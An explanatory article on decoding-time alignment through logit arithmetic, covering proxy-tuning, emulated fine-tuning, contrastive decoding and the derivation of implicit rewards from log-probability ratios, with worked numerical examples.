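# Decoding-time alignment through logit arithmetic

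## What does it mean to combine the logits of language models?

Decoding-time alignment methods change how a language model behaves while it generates text, without changing its trained parameters. More often, developers take a model that can continue any passage of text and train it further until it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Logit arithmetic aims for much the same result by adjusting the model's output. At each step of generation, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every word that could come next. Logit arithmetic adds a correction to these scores before a word is chosen. The correction is the difference between the scores of two other models, one with alignment training and one without. Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning both take this difference from a pair of small models and apply it to a large one.

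### From scores to text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. The units it predicts are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while words in other languages split into more pieces. A German example in the same textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary.

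The neural network puts out one real number for each entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z₁*) + exp(*z₂*) + … )

where *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*. Jurafsky and Martin work through a vocabulary of only four words, "all", "the", "your" and "that", with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The exponentials are about 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to roughly 7.49, so the probabilities come out at 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Only the gaps between logits count. A token whose logit lies 0.69 above another's is twice as probable, since exp(0.69) is about 2, and this holds wherever on the scale the two logits happen to sit.

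The next step, called decoding, is to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to give generic and repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, but the many rare tokens together hold enough probability to produce a strange sentence now and then. A common compromise is to divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, and then sample. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. With any of these methods, the program appends the chosen token to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the response.

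Logit arithmetic changes the logits after the network computes them and before the softmax, so it works with any of these rules. When several models are combined, each receives the same text so far, including the tokens chosen using the combined scores.

### Base models and aligned models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. In an early example from Jurafsky and Martin, the prompt asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable guess about what might follow such a line on a web page.

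Supervised fine-tuning addresses the problem by continuing to train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict tokens, but only those of the response. Preference training usually comes next. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. In one such pair, a parent wants the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone; the chosen response declines and the rejected one agrees.

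An aligned model is one that has been fine-tuned on instructions, human preferences or safety data, and its reference model is the model before that training. The word "aligned" describes how the model was trained and guarantees little beyond that. For example, Jurafsky and Martin quote a preference dataset in which the chosen answer to a question about ketchup falsely states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Such data still seems to help, provided the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

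An aligned model and its reference model usually share a vocabulary, so one can run both on any text and subtract one model's logits from the other's, token by token.

### Adding and subtracting

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key, and a reply can begin with only three tokens: "Sure", "Sorry" or "That". The target model, whose output we want to change, is a large base model. The method adds the logits of the expert, a small aligned model, to the target's logits and subtracts the logits of the anti-expert, the base version of that small model. The probabilities below are invented.

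| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "That" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Anti-expert | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Expert ÷ anti-expert | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Target × that ratio | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After renormalising | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The fifth row sums to 0.90, so we divide each entry by 0.90 to make the probabilities sum to 1. "Sorry" is now more likely than "Sure". "That" has gained slightly, even though the two small models agree about it, because the total before dividing was less than 1.

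The same calculation works in logits if we use the natural logarithm of each probability as its logit. The target model's logits are −0.51, −1.61 and −1.61. The expert's logits minus the anti-expert's are −0.69, +0.69 and 0. Adding these differences to the target's logits gives −1.20, −0.92 and −1.61. The softmax takes the exponentials of these sums, which are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20, and divides them by their total as before. The two methods agree because exp(*a* + *b*) equals exp(*a*) × exp(*b*), and exp(*a* − *b*) equals exp(*a*) ÷ exp(*b*). *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022), which describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences with an expert and an anti-expert, also observes that the exponential inside the softmax turns a weighted sum of logits back into a product of probabilities.

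Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, describe the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's as a way of voting on tokens. A token is upvoted when the expert's probability is much higher than the anti-expert's, and downvoted when it is much lower. When the two are close, the ratio is near 1 and the large target model's probability changes little, apart from renormalisation. The large model's probabilities therefore still determine most of the text, as long as the small expert and anti-expert differ at only some tokens.

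The example used log-probabilities as logits. Real logits are rarely log-probabilities, but this doesn't affect the result, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 3 to each of the target model's logits, for example, gives 2.49, 1.39 and 1.39. Each exponential grows by a factor of exp(3), about 20, and so does their total, so the factor cancels when the softmax divides one by the other. Merchant and Levy note that a model's logits equal its log-probabilities plus a constant, which depends on the text so far but is the same for every candidate token. When the logits of three models are combined, their constants combine into one, which the softmax removes. Logits and log-probabilities are therefore interchangeable in this arithmetic, and the difference between two models' logits for a token is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities,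 plus a constant. Multiplying every logit by a constant, however, usually does change the probabilities, as the effect of temperature shows.

The arithmetic requires the models to share a vocabulary, because adding one model's score for "Sorry" to another model's score for a different token would produce nonsense. The models don't have to share anything else, and the methods are interesting because the models can differ in size.

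Softmax turns any combination of three sets of logits into a valid distribution, but not necessarily the right one. Merchant and Levy note that a correction of this form can recover the desired distribution only if that distribution differs from the target model's by a multiple of the small models' logit difference. Whether this condition holds, even approximately, has to be tested by experiment.

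### Why multiply and not average?

A more familiar way to combine models is to average their probabilities rather than multiply them. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes both operations as ways of sampling a token. Averaging is equivalent to picking one of the models at random and drawing a token from it, while multiplying is equivalent to drawing a token from every model at once and keeping the result only when all the draws agree.

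Averaging and multiplying probabilities give very different results when models disagree sharply. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001. The average is about 0.25, so the token will be sampled about a quarter of the time. The product is 0.0005 before renormalisation, so the token will almost never be sampled unless the products for all other tokens are similarly small. A single model can therefore nearly rule out a token in a product, but not in an average. Averaging may also select a token that the other models rate as very unlikely, and all the models must then continue from text that those models would rarely have produced.

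Geoffrey Hinton introduced the product of experts as a general technique in 1999, and Merchant and Levy present their method as building on it. They also test an outright veto, in which the decoder takes the tokens with the largest gap between anti-expert and expert and sets their logits to minus infinity, which multiplies their probability by zero.

Subtracting logits carries a risk that adding them does not, because it divides by a probability, and dividing by a very small number gives a large one. Suppose the target model gives an odd token a probability of 0.001, the expert gives it 0.01 and the anti-expert gives it 0.0001. The expert's probability is 100 times the anti-expert's, so the token's weight before renormalisation is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, although none of the three models gave it a probability above 0.01. Averaging the three probabilities could not do this, because an average always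 lies between its lowest and highest inputs.

### Distance and strength

It helps to have a measure of how far a correction has moved a model. The usual one is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). For distributions *A* and *B* over the same tokens it is

KL(*A* ‖ *B*) = sum over tokens of *A*(token) × ln( *A*(token) / *B*(token) )

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Let *A* be the steered distribution from the example and *B* the target model's original one. "Sure" contributes 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.60), or −0.196. "Sorry" contributes 0.355 and "That" 0.023. The sum is 0.18 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric: with *A* and *B* exchanged the same pair gives 0.17.

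So far the method has added the logit difference exactly as it came. It can also add half of it, or twice as much. Let λ, the strength, be the number that multiplies the difference:

steered logit = target logit + λ × (expert logit − anti-expert logit)

Combining the logits multiplies the target model's probability for each token by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power λ. Setting λ = 0 leaves the target model unchanged, and λ = 1 gives the plain addition worked through above. The invented example gives the following results.

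| Strength λ | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "That" | KL from the target model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Doubling the strength λ from 1 to 2 more than triples the divergence here. Strength scales only the correction, whereas temperature rescales all the logits, including the target model's.

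Notation varies between papers. Merchant and Levy write α instead of λ, as do Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, which introduced proxy-tuning. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* uses separate weights for the expert and the anti-expert, which reduce to a single λ only when they are equal.

### Why align a model during generation?

One reason is that the weights, the numbers learned in training, may be unavailable. The owner of a closed model lets outsiders use it through an app or a programming interface but keeps the weights private, so outsiders cannot retrain it on their own machines. Liu and colleagues designed proxy-tuning with this case in mind, since it needs a model's scores over the vocabulary but not its weights. The owner must still disclose those scores. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface returned log-probabilities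 for only the five most probable tokens.

Even when a large model's weights are public, fine-tuning it can be too expensive. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and most laboratories can't afford to fine-tune a model of that size, though they can afford to tune a small one. Merchant and Levy faced the same problem of cost in finance. A model can't be fairly tested on forecasting a year's share prices if its training data already covered them, but training a frontier model from scratch on older text would be prohibitively expensive. They instead trained two small models, one on material to forget and one on material to retain, and used the difference between their logits to steer the large model. This is the same arithmetic used for alignment, although their purpose was unrelated to safety.

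Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, class logit-difference methods as "training-free". The label is loose, because someone has to train the small aligned model. Running extra models at every token also takes more compute. But the large model's parameters don't change, which Pan and colleagues count as an advantage in itself because fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

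Finally, the strength λ is set at decoding time, so it can change from one request to the next, whereas fine-tuning fixes a model's behaviour until someone retrains it. An operator could run one large model with a high λ for a children's tutor and a lower λ for a novelist, or swap in a different pair of small models for a different objective. Anyone who controls the decoder can also set λ to zero and get the base model back.

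## How do proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning work?

Proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning are two names for one procedure. Liu and colleagues gave it the first name, and Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, gave it the second. Both groups compute the probabilities of the next token as

softmax( target logits + small aligned logits − small base logits )

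In a typical setup, the target is Meta's Llama 2 70B, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The small aligned model is Llama 2 7B Chat, and the small base model is Llama 2 7B, from which Meta trained the chat model. Combining the three models this way is the steering formula with a strength of 1. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used the formula before either paper, to make text less toxic.

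### One step of generation

The procedure takes only a few lines of code. Northeastern University's teaching notebook *Proxy Tuning* implements it with Llama 3.1 8B as the target and two 1B models as the small pair, one fine-tuned on arithmetic word problems.

1. The program runs all three models on the prompt and the response so far. Each run is called a forward pass.
2. It adds the small aligned model's logits to the target's and subtracts the small base model's, token by token.
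3. It applies the softmax and picks a token, which in the notebook is always the most probable one.
4. It appends the chosen token to the text that all three models read at the next step.

The small aligned model only scores candidates for the next token of a shared reply, which may contain words that the model would rarely generate on its own.

The notebook gives all three models the same prompt, but the prompts can differ. Liu and colleagues gave the two base models the plain question. For the chat model, they wrapped the question in the markers that Llama 2 Chat uses around a user's instruction, and put any cue such as "Answer:" after the closing marker so that it would begin the response. On TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions, only the chat model also received a system message telling it to be helpful, safe and honest. All three models continue the same response but from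 different prompts, so the logit difference in these experiments includes the effects of the template and, on TruthfulQA, the system message, as well as the training.

The correction usually doesn't change which token is most probable. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the target model's most probable token at 13.5% of positions on arithmetic problems and 24.6% on prompts made up of hateful statements, with two other test sets in between. These changes were most frequent at the start of a response, but correcting only the first few tokens had limited effect because the base model tends to fall into endless repetition without further correction.

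### Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris in 1955. Suppose the reply can begin with only three tokens. The probabilities here are invented.

| | "1955" | "Paris" | "Shanghai" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model (target) | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Small aligned model | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
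| Small aligned ÷ small base | 0.067 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Result | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

The large base model favours a true fact that doesn't answer the question. The small aligned model nearly always names a city, but it is as likely to name the wrong one as the right one. Between them they give "Paris" a probability of 0.84, far above what either gives it alone. (The products happen to sum to 1, so the last row needs no renormalising.)

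Fine-tuning the small model cut the probability of "1955" by a factor of 15 and multiplied the probability of each city by 2.4. In logits, the difference is −2.71 for the year and +0.88 for each city. Adding the same amount to both cities' logits doesn't change the odds between them, so "Paris" stays seven times as likely as "Shanghai", just as in the large base model. The small pair therefore steers the answer toward a city, while the preference for Paris comes from the large model.

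This works even when the small models are badly wrong about the fact. Suppose the small base model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.36, and the small aligned model gives them 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. On its own, the small aligned model would usually answer "Shanghai". But both small models rate "Shanghai" nine times as likely as "Paris", so the error cancels in the ratio of aligned to base probability, which is 2.25 for each city. The resulting probabilities are 0.10, 0.79 and 0.11. However, any change that fine-tuning made to the small model's odds between the cities does carry over to the result. In this example, fine-tuning would have to shift those odds towards "Shanghai" by more than a factor of seven to make it more likely than "Paris".

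Real outputs are broadly consistent with this division of labour. On arithmetic problems, Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning raised the probability of the top token by an average of 0.131 to the left of equals signs, where the model has to set up the right calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where only one number is correct. Part of that gap may exist because the base model already gives the result of a calculation a high probability, which leaves less room for an increase. On TruthfulQA, the tokens whose probability rose most came from phrases used to dispute a question's assumptions, such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

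### The same sum, regrouped

Addition can be done in any order, so the formula can also be written as

small aligned logits + (large base logits − small base logits)

The correction now applies to the small aligned model. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the large base model's probabilities divided by the small base model's are 1, 1.75 and 0.25. Multiplying the small aligned model's 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 by these ratios gives 0.04, 0.84 and 0.12 again. In the conference version of their paper, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) call the part in brackets the "up-scaling delta". It represents what a model gains from being larger, as estimated from two base models.

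On this view, the correction should act mostly on facts. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, a user asks about the calories in cauliflower. The combined model's probabilities stay close to the small chat model's through most of the reply, including the polite opening, but diverge at the number of calories and at the word "weight".

The part in brackets was already a decoding method on its own. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) generated text by favouring tokens whose log-probability was much higher under a large model than under a small one, called the amateur. Neither model had alignment training, and the aim was better prose. Language models tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic, and small models do so more than large ones, so subtracting the small model's scores penalises both problems. In one example, the large model put much of its probability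 on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which had already appeared in the text, and only 0.1 on the correct continuation, "1961". The small model gave "1961" far less, so the subtraction moved it to the top. Human raters comparing texts for coherence preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples only from the most probable tokens.

The subtraction fails without a safeguard. Li and colleagues found that the nonsense token "NetMessage" had the largest gap in the same example. The large model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion, but that was still tens of thousands of times higher than the small model's 8 in a hundred trillion. Easy tokens can also lose to nonsense. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the gap is almost zero and nearly any odd token could score higher. Li and colleagues therefore allow only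 tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most likely token. This removes "NetMessage" and often leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

Proxy-tuning is less prone to both failures because it multiplies the ratio by the small aligned model's own probability. If that model also gives "orn" 99%, then "orn" keeps its 99%. If it gives "NetMessage" the same tiny probability as the small base model does, the two cancel and the token ends up at 3 in a billion, as in the large model. Problems arise only when the two small models assign different probabilities to a rare token. Mitchell and colleagues tested a filter for such cases, which sets the ratio of large to small base model probabilities to 1 for any token outside the set that the small aligned model rates most probable. Factual errors fell from 0.300 to 0.289 per response when the set covered 95% of the probability, but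 rose to about 0.35 when it covered 90% or 80%, so there is little sign that the method needs the filter.

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* that subtracting a small model's logits from a large model's helps because it extrapolates to a still larger model. If each token's logit changes linearly with the logarithm of model size, then a large model's logits minus a fraction of a small model's are, apart from an overall scaling, the logits of a larger model that nobody has trained. For example, subtracting half the logits of a 125-million-parameter model from those of a 13-billion-parameter model, which is 104 times larger, gives the scaled logits of a hypothetical model 104 times larger again, with about 1.35 trillion parameters.

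The straight line is only an approximation, and Chang and colleagues describe how it can mislead. When a question's clues point to bees, even a tiny model gives "Bees" a high score, but only the large model also gives some weight to "Invertebrates". Extending the trend past the large model then ranks "Invertebrates" first. Proxy-tuning at a strength of 1 relies less on this assumption, because it adds the difference between the large and small base models' scores to a small model's scores, which should approximate a model of the large one's size and no larger.

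Contrastive decoding also doesn't account for what the user wants. In the Yo-Yo Ma example it would choose "Paris", but only because the small base model is uncertain about the city. If the small base model had given "1955" a probability of 0.30 and each city 0.35, the ratios would be 2, 1 and 0.14, and contrastive decoding would choose "1955".

The term "contrastive decoding" now covers a family of methods. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding, defines it by a formula in which one set of logits serves as both target and expert, and the anti-expert can be almost anything, such as the same model without a passage the user supplied or with a distorted copy of an image. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the decoder's behaviour depends on what differs between the two predictions. Li and colleagues contrast models of different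 sizes, whereas proxy-tuning contrasts two small models that differ in alignment training.

This may explain why results differ on how crude the small models can be. Li and colleagues found that replacing the amateur with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences, made the text worse because its mistakes no longer resembled the large model's. Merchant and Levy got strong results with n-gram models that use only the previous two tokens, but they used a pair of them trained on different data, and mistakes that both models in a pair make cancel out.

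### Up-scaling and down-scaling

The formula does not require the target to be the larger model. Mitchell and colleagues treat the size of the model that supplies the pretraining and the size of the pair that supplies the fine-tuning as separate choices. They compared four combinations using Llama 2.

| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chat model | 7B | 7B | 7B chat |
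| Up-scaling | 70B | 7B | 70B base + (7B chat − 7B base) |
| Down-scaling | 7B | 70B | 7B base + (70B chat − 70B base) |
| Large chat model | 70B | 70B | 70B chat |

When the two sizes match, the base model's logits cancel and the formula returns the ordinary chat model. Up-scaling approximates the fine-tuned version of a large model that nobody has fine-tuned. Down-scaling does the same for a small model, but it has little practical use because it requires the large chat model, and running that model alone would take less compute and give better results. Up-scaling needs one pass through a large base model, which companies often release freely, and two through small models. The small models add proportionally less compute as the gap in size grows.

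Later researchers have mostly focused on up-scaling. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), for instance, uses a 1.5B model trained to reason at length, backtrack and check its own work to steer a 32B model that has not had that training.

### Two reasons for the same formula

Emulated fine-tuning began as an experiment, and down-scaling makes sense in that context. Many researchers suspected that a model gets its knowledge and skills from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly selects among them. This is hard to test directly because a base model usually needs a carefully written prompt to do a task at all, so the result depends on the prompt. Mitchell and colleagues varied the scale of one stage at a time. Up-scaling enlarges the pretraining while the fine-tuning stays small, and down-scaling does the reverse. More pretraining mainly improved factual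 accuracy, and more fine-tuning mainly improved helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4. They derive the formula from a theory of fine-tuning as reward maximisation, which defines a distribution over whole responses. They treat the token-by-token version as an approximation to that distribution.

Liu and colleagues wanted a practical way to tune models whose weights are unavailable, and they defined success as closing the gap between the base model and its directly tuned version. They start from the token-level formula and offer no theory of rewards. Their small expert does not have to be a chat model. They also used one that Meta had trained further on code, and others that they fine-tuned themselves on trivia questions or arithmetic.

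Liu and colleagues describe emulated fine-tuning as mainly a tool for separating the two stages of training, and say that Mitchell and colleagues had not measured it on existing benchmarks. That was fair to the 2023 version of Mitchell and colleagues' paper, but in the conference version they added a standard programming test, on which they up-scaled a 7B chat model with a 70B base model.

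## Why can a difference in logits stand for alignment training?

The theory behind emulated fine-tuning treats alignment training as maximising a reward. The argument is exact for an aligned model and its own reference model, but it becomes an assumption when a larger model replaces the reference model, which is the step that makes the method useful.

### The objective and its solution

Preference training often starts from a reward function, which gives every response to a prompt a number. In practice this is usually a second neural network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. Maximising the reward alone works badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best model would then always give the single highest-scoring response, even if many others were nearly as good. A learned reward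 is also unreliable on text unlike its training data. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from its reference model. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training looks for the model that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. The distributions here are over whole responses, not single tokens.

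This example reuses the question about the locked car and treats "Sure", "Sorry" and "That" as three complete replies. The reference model is the small base model from the earlier example, the rewards are invented, and β is 1.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "That" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reward *r* | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| exp(*r*/β) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Reference × exp(*r*/β) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
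| Divided by the total, 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A model that always replied "Sorry" would have the highest expected reward, 1.39, but its divergence from the reference is 1.61 nats, so it scores −0.22 on the objective. The reference model has no divergence penalty and scores 0.55. The distribution in the last row scores 0.69, the highest possible score.

The same recipe gives the optimum for any reward:

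optimal(*y*) = reference(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

Here *y* is a response, and Z is the sum of reference(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible responses to the prompt. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats in compact form, takes three steps.

1. Write the objective as an average, over the model's responses, of *r*(*y*) − β ln( model(*y*) / reference(*y*) ).
2. Replace *r*(*y*) with β ln exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and merge the logarithms. The average becomes −β ln( model(*y*) / [reference(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)] ).
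3. The expression in square brackets equals Z × optimal(*y*), so the objective is β ln Z − β × KL(model ‖ optimal).

Z doesn't depend on the model, so the best result is a last divergence of zero, which happens only when the model matches the optimal distribution.

This result is exact, but it describes the optimum over all possible distributions. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and training may stop before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

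### Reading the reward off the model

Taking logarithms and solving for *r* gives

*r*(*y*) = β ln( optimal(*y*) / reference(*y*) ) + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible responses of just ten tokens. But Z is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the optimum, just as a constant added to every logit cancels out of the softmax.

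The remaining term, β times the log-probability ratio, is the implicit reward. In the example, it equals the original reward minus ln 2, which gives −0.69 for "Sure", +0.69 for "Sorry" and 0 for "That". These are also the logit differences from the first worked example. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has this form. The constant cancels from the standard model of human preferences, which uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. They could therefore train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). However, because the constant varies between prompts, the implicit reward can't be used to compare responses to different prompts.

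The coefficient β also cancels, because the implicit reward is β times a log-ratio and the solution divides the reward by β. We can therefore add the log-ratio during decoding without knowing the β used in training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves that, for whole responses, multiplying the log-ratio by a strength λ has the same effect as training with a different β.

### Is every fine-tuned model optimal for something?

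Mitchell and colleagues apply this reasoning to any fine-tuned model, including models that never saw a reward. Their Vicuna and Falcon chat models, for example, had only supervised fine-tuning on conversations. To check the claim, define the reward as the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to its reference and put it into the solution with β = 1:

reference(*y*) × fine-tuned(*y*) / reference(*y*) = fine-tuned(*y*)

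The reference model cancels, and the normalizing constant Z is 1. This requires only that the reference model give every response nonzero probability, which a softmax over finite logits always does. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result and calls the correspondence between models and rewards "somewhat obvious".

The claim is an identity, so it would also hold for a model fine-tuned on random strings or one ruined by a software bug. It therefore can't show that the implicit reward is the one the developers intended.

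There is good reason to doubt that the implicit reward matches the true one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that DPO finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards that the network can express. The network usually can't express the true reward itself, and the resulting model can then reverse some preferences or even earn a lower average reward than the base model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which a small extra layer computes from the network's internal representation of the response. Both kinds used the same initial language models and preference data. The implicit rewards were less accurate at ranking paraphrased or translated responses, though they did about as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Their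 explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens. Training can raise the implicit reward of one response while lowering that of another with the same meaning. This is a concern for up-scaling, since a large model may word its answers differently from the small model's training examples.

Some researchers derive a reward for supervised fine-tuning in a different way. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the usual training loss is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a related result for models trained on next-token prediction assumes that the training data are close to optimal. Under that assumption, the reward has some meaning beyond the identity, but how much depends on the quality of the examples.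 Conversations that users chose to share publicly, such as those used to train Vicuna, may not be close to optimal.

### The reference model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same solution as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises. The reference model is the prior, exp(*r*/β) is the evidence, and the optimal model is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimal model is the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Similarly, a strict ban on swearing gives responses that contain a swear word a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged.

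This view separates choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to approximate the posterior, while decoding-time methods are meant to sample from it directly. The simplest such method discards any unacceptable response and draws another. Either approach can fail because the target is wrong or because the approximation is poor. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain, for instance, why reward in training runs grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

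In Bayesian terms, up-scaling keeps the evidence and replaces the prior with a better-informed one. This would be legitimate if the evidence depended only on the response and what people want. But we can measure the evidence only through the small pair's log-ratio, which also depends on the small base model and how its training went.

### Swapping in a larger reference model

Mitchell and colleagues call the swap scale decoupling. In terms of whole responses, it gives

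combined(*y*) = large base(*y*) × small aligned(*y*) / small base(*y*) / Z

Chijiwa and colleagues compare the problems before and after the swap. The reward stays the same, and only the reference model in the KL penalty changes. The combined distribution is therefore the exact optimum of a new objective, which rewards outputs with a high log-ratio under the small pair and penalises departures from the large base model. Because the reference models don't cancel, Z is no longer 1, and in the first worked example it was 0.90.

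The assumption is that this optimum resembles what fine-tuning the large model would have produced. Direct fine-tuning would give the large model its own implicit reward. The combined distribution equals that of the fine-tuned large model only if the two implicit rewards differ only by a constant for each prompt.

This would happen if both models trained on the same reward with the same β and reached the optimum. Each implicit reward would then equal the shared reward minus a constant, and the combined distribution would be exactly right. Real training falls short of this ideal, for example by stopping early, and may do so differently for models of different sizes.

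Supervised fine-tuning can break the assumption even when training is perfect. Suppose half the training examples for a question give reply A and half give reply B, and both models learn this split.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Small fine-tuned model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Large base model | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large fine-tuned model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Combined distribution | 0.90 | 0.10 |

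In the small pair, fine-tuning doubles the probability of A to offset the small base model's bias towards B. The large base model doesn't have that bias, so applying the same correction raises its probability of A further, when fine-tuning the large model would have lowered it.

Chijiwa and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, and the reward never favours any one output too strongly, then the divergence between the old tuned model and the new combination is at most proportional to the square root of ε. The bound is tight only when the base models are nearly the same, so it is of little use for up-scaling, which is worthwhile because they differ. It also compares the combination with the small tuned model rather than with a fine-tuned version of the large one.

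The case for the assumption is therefore mostly empirical. *RAST* (2025), which transfers the effects of reinforcement learning from a small model to larger ones, hypothesises that the training changes the probabilities of a few tokens tied to reasoning habits and leaves most knowledge unchanged. If so, a correction learned on a small model might suit a large one. An experiment by Razin and colleagues gives some indirect support. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of routes through a graph, where only one route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. The model's implicit reward picked out the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model failed to generate a single valid route. A small pair of models may therefore be able to identify good answers that it can't generate, which is what it must do to guide a more capable target model. But the assumption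 fails for some model pairs and tasks, so each new combination needs testing.

### What does the log-ratio of one token measure?

The derivation concerns complete responses, but the decoder chooses one token at a time. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward splits exactly into one log-ratio per token. The meaning of each log-ratio is less obvious, since a reward model usually scores only the finished response.

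Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, answer this for a model that is optimal for its reward. Let V be the value of an unfinished response, meaning the best expected reward from that point on, after subtracting the KL penalty. For each token,

β × log-ratio = reward for the token + V(text with the token) − V(text before it)

The right-hand side is the token's advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than expected from that position. For most tokens the immediate reward is zero, so the log-ratio is the change in value.

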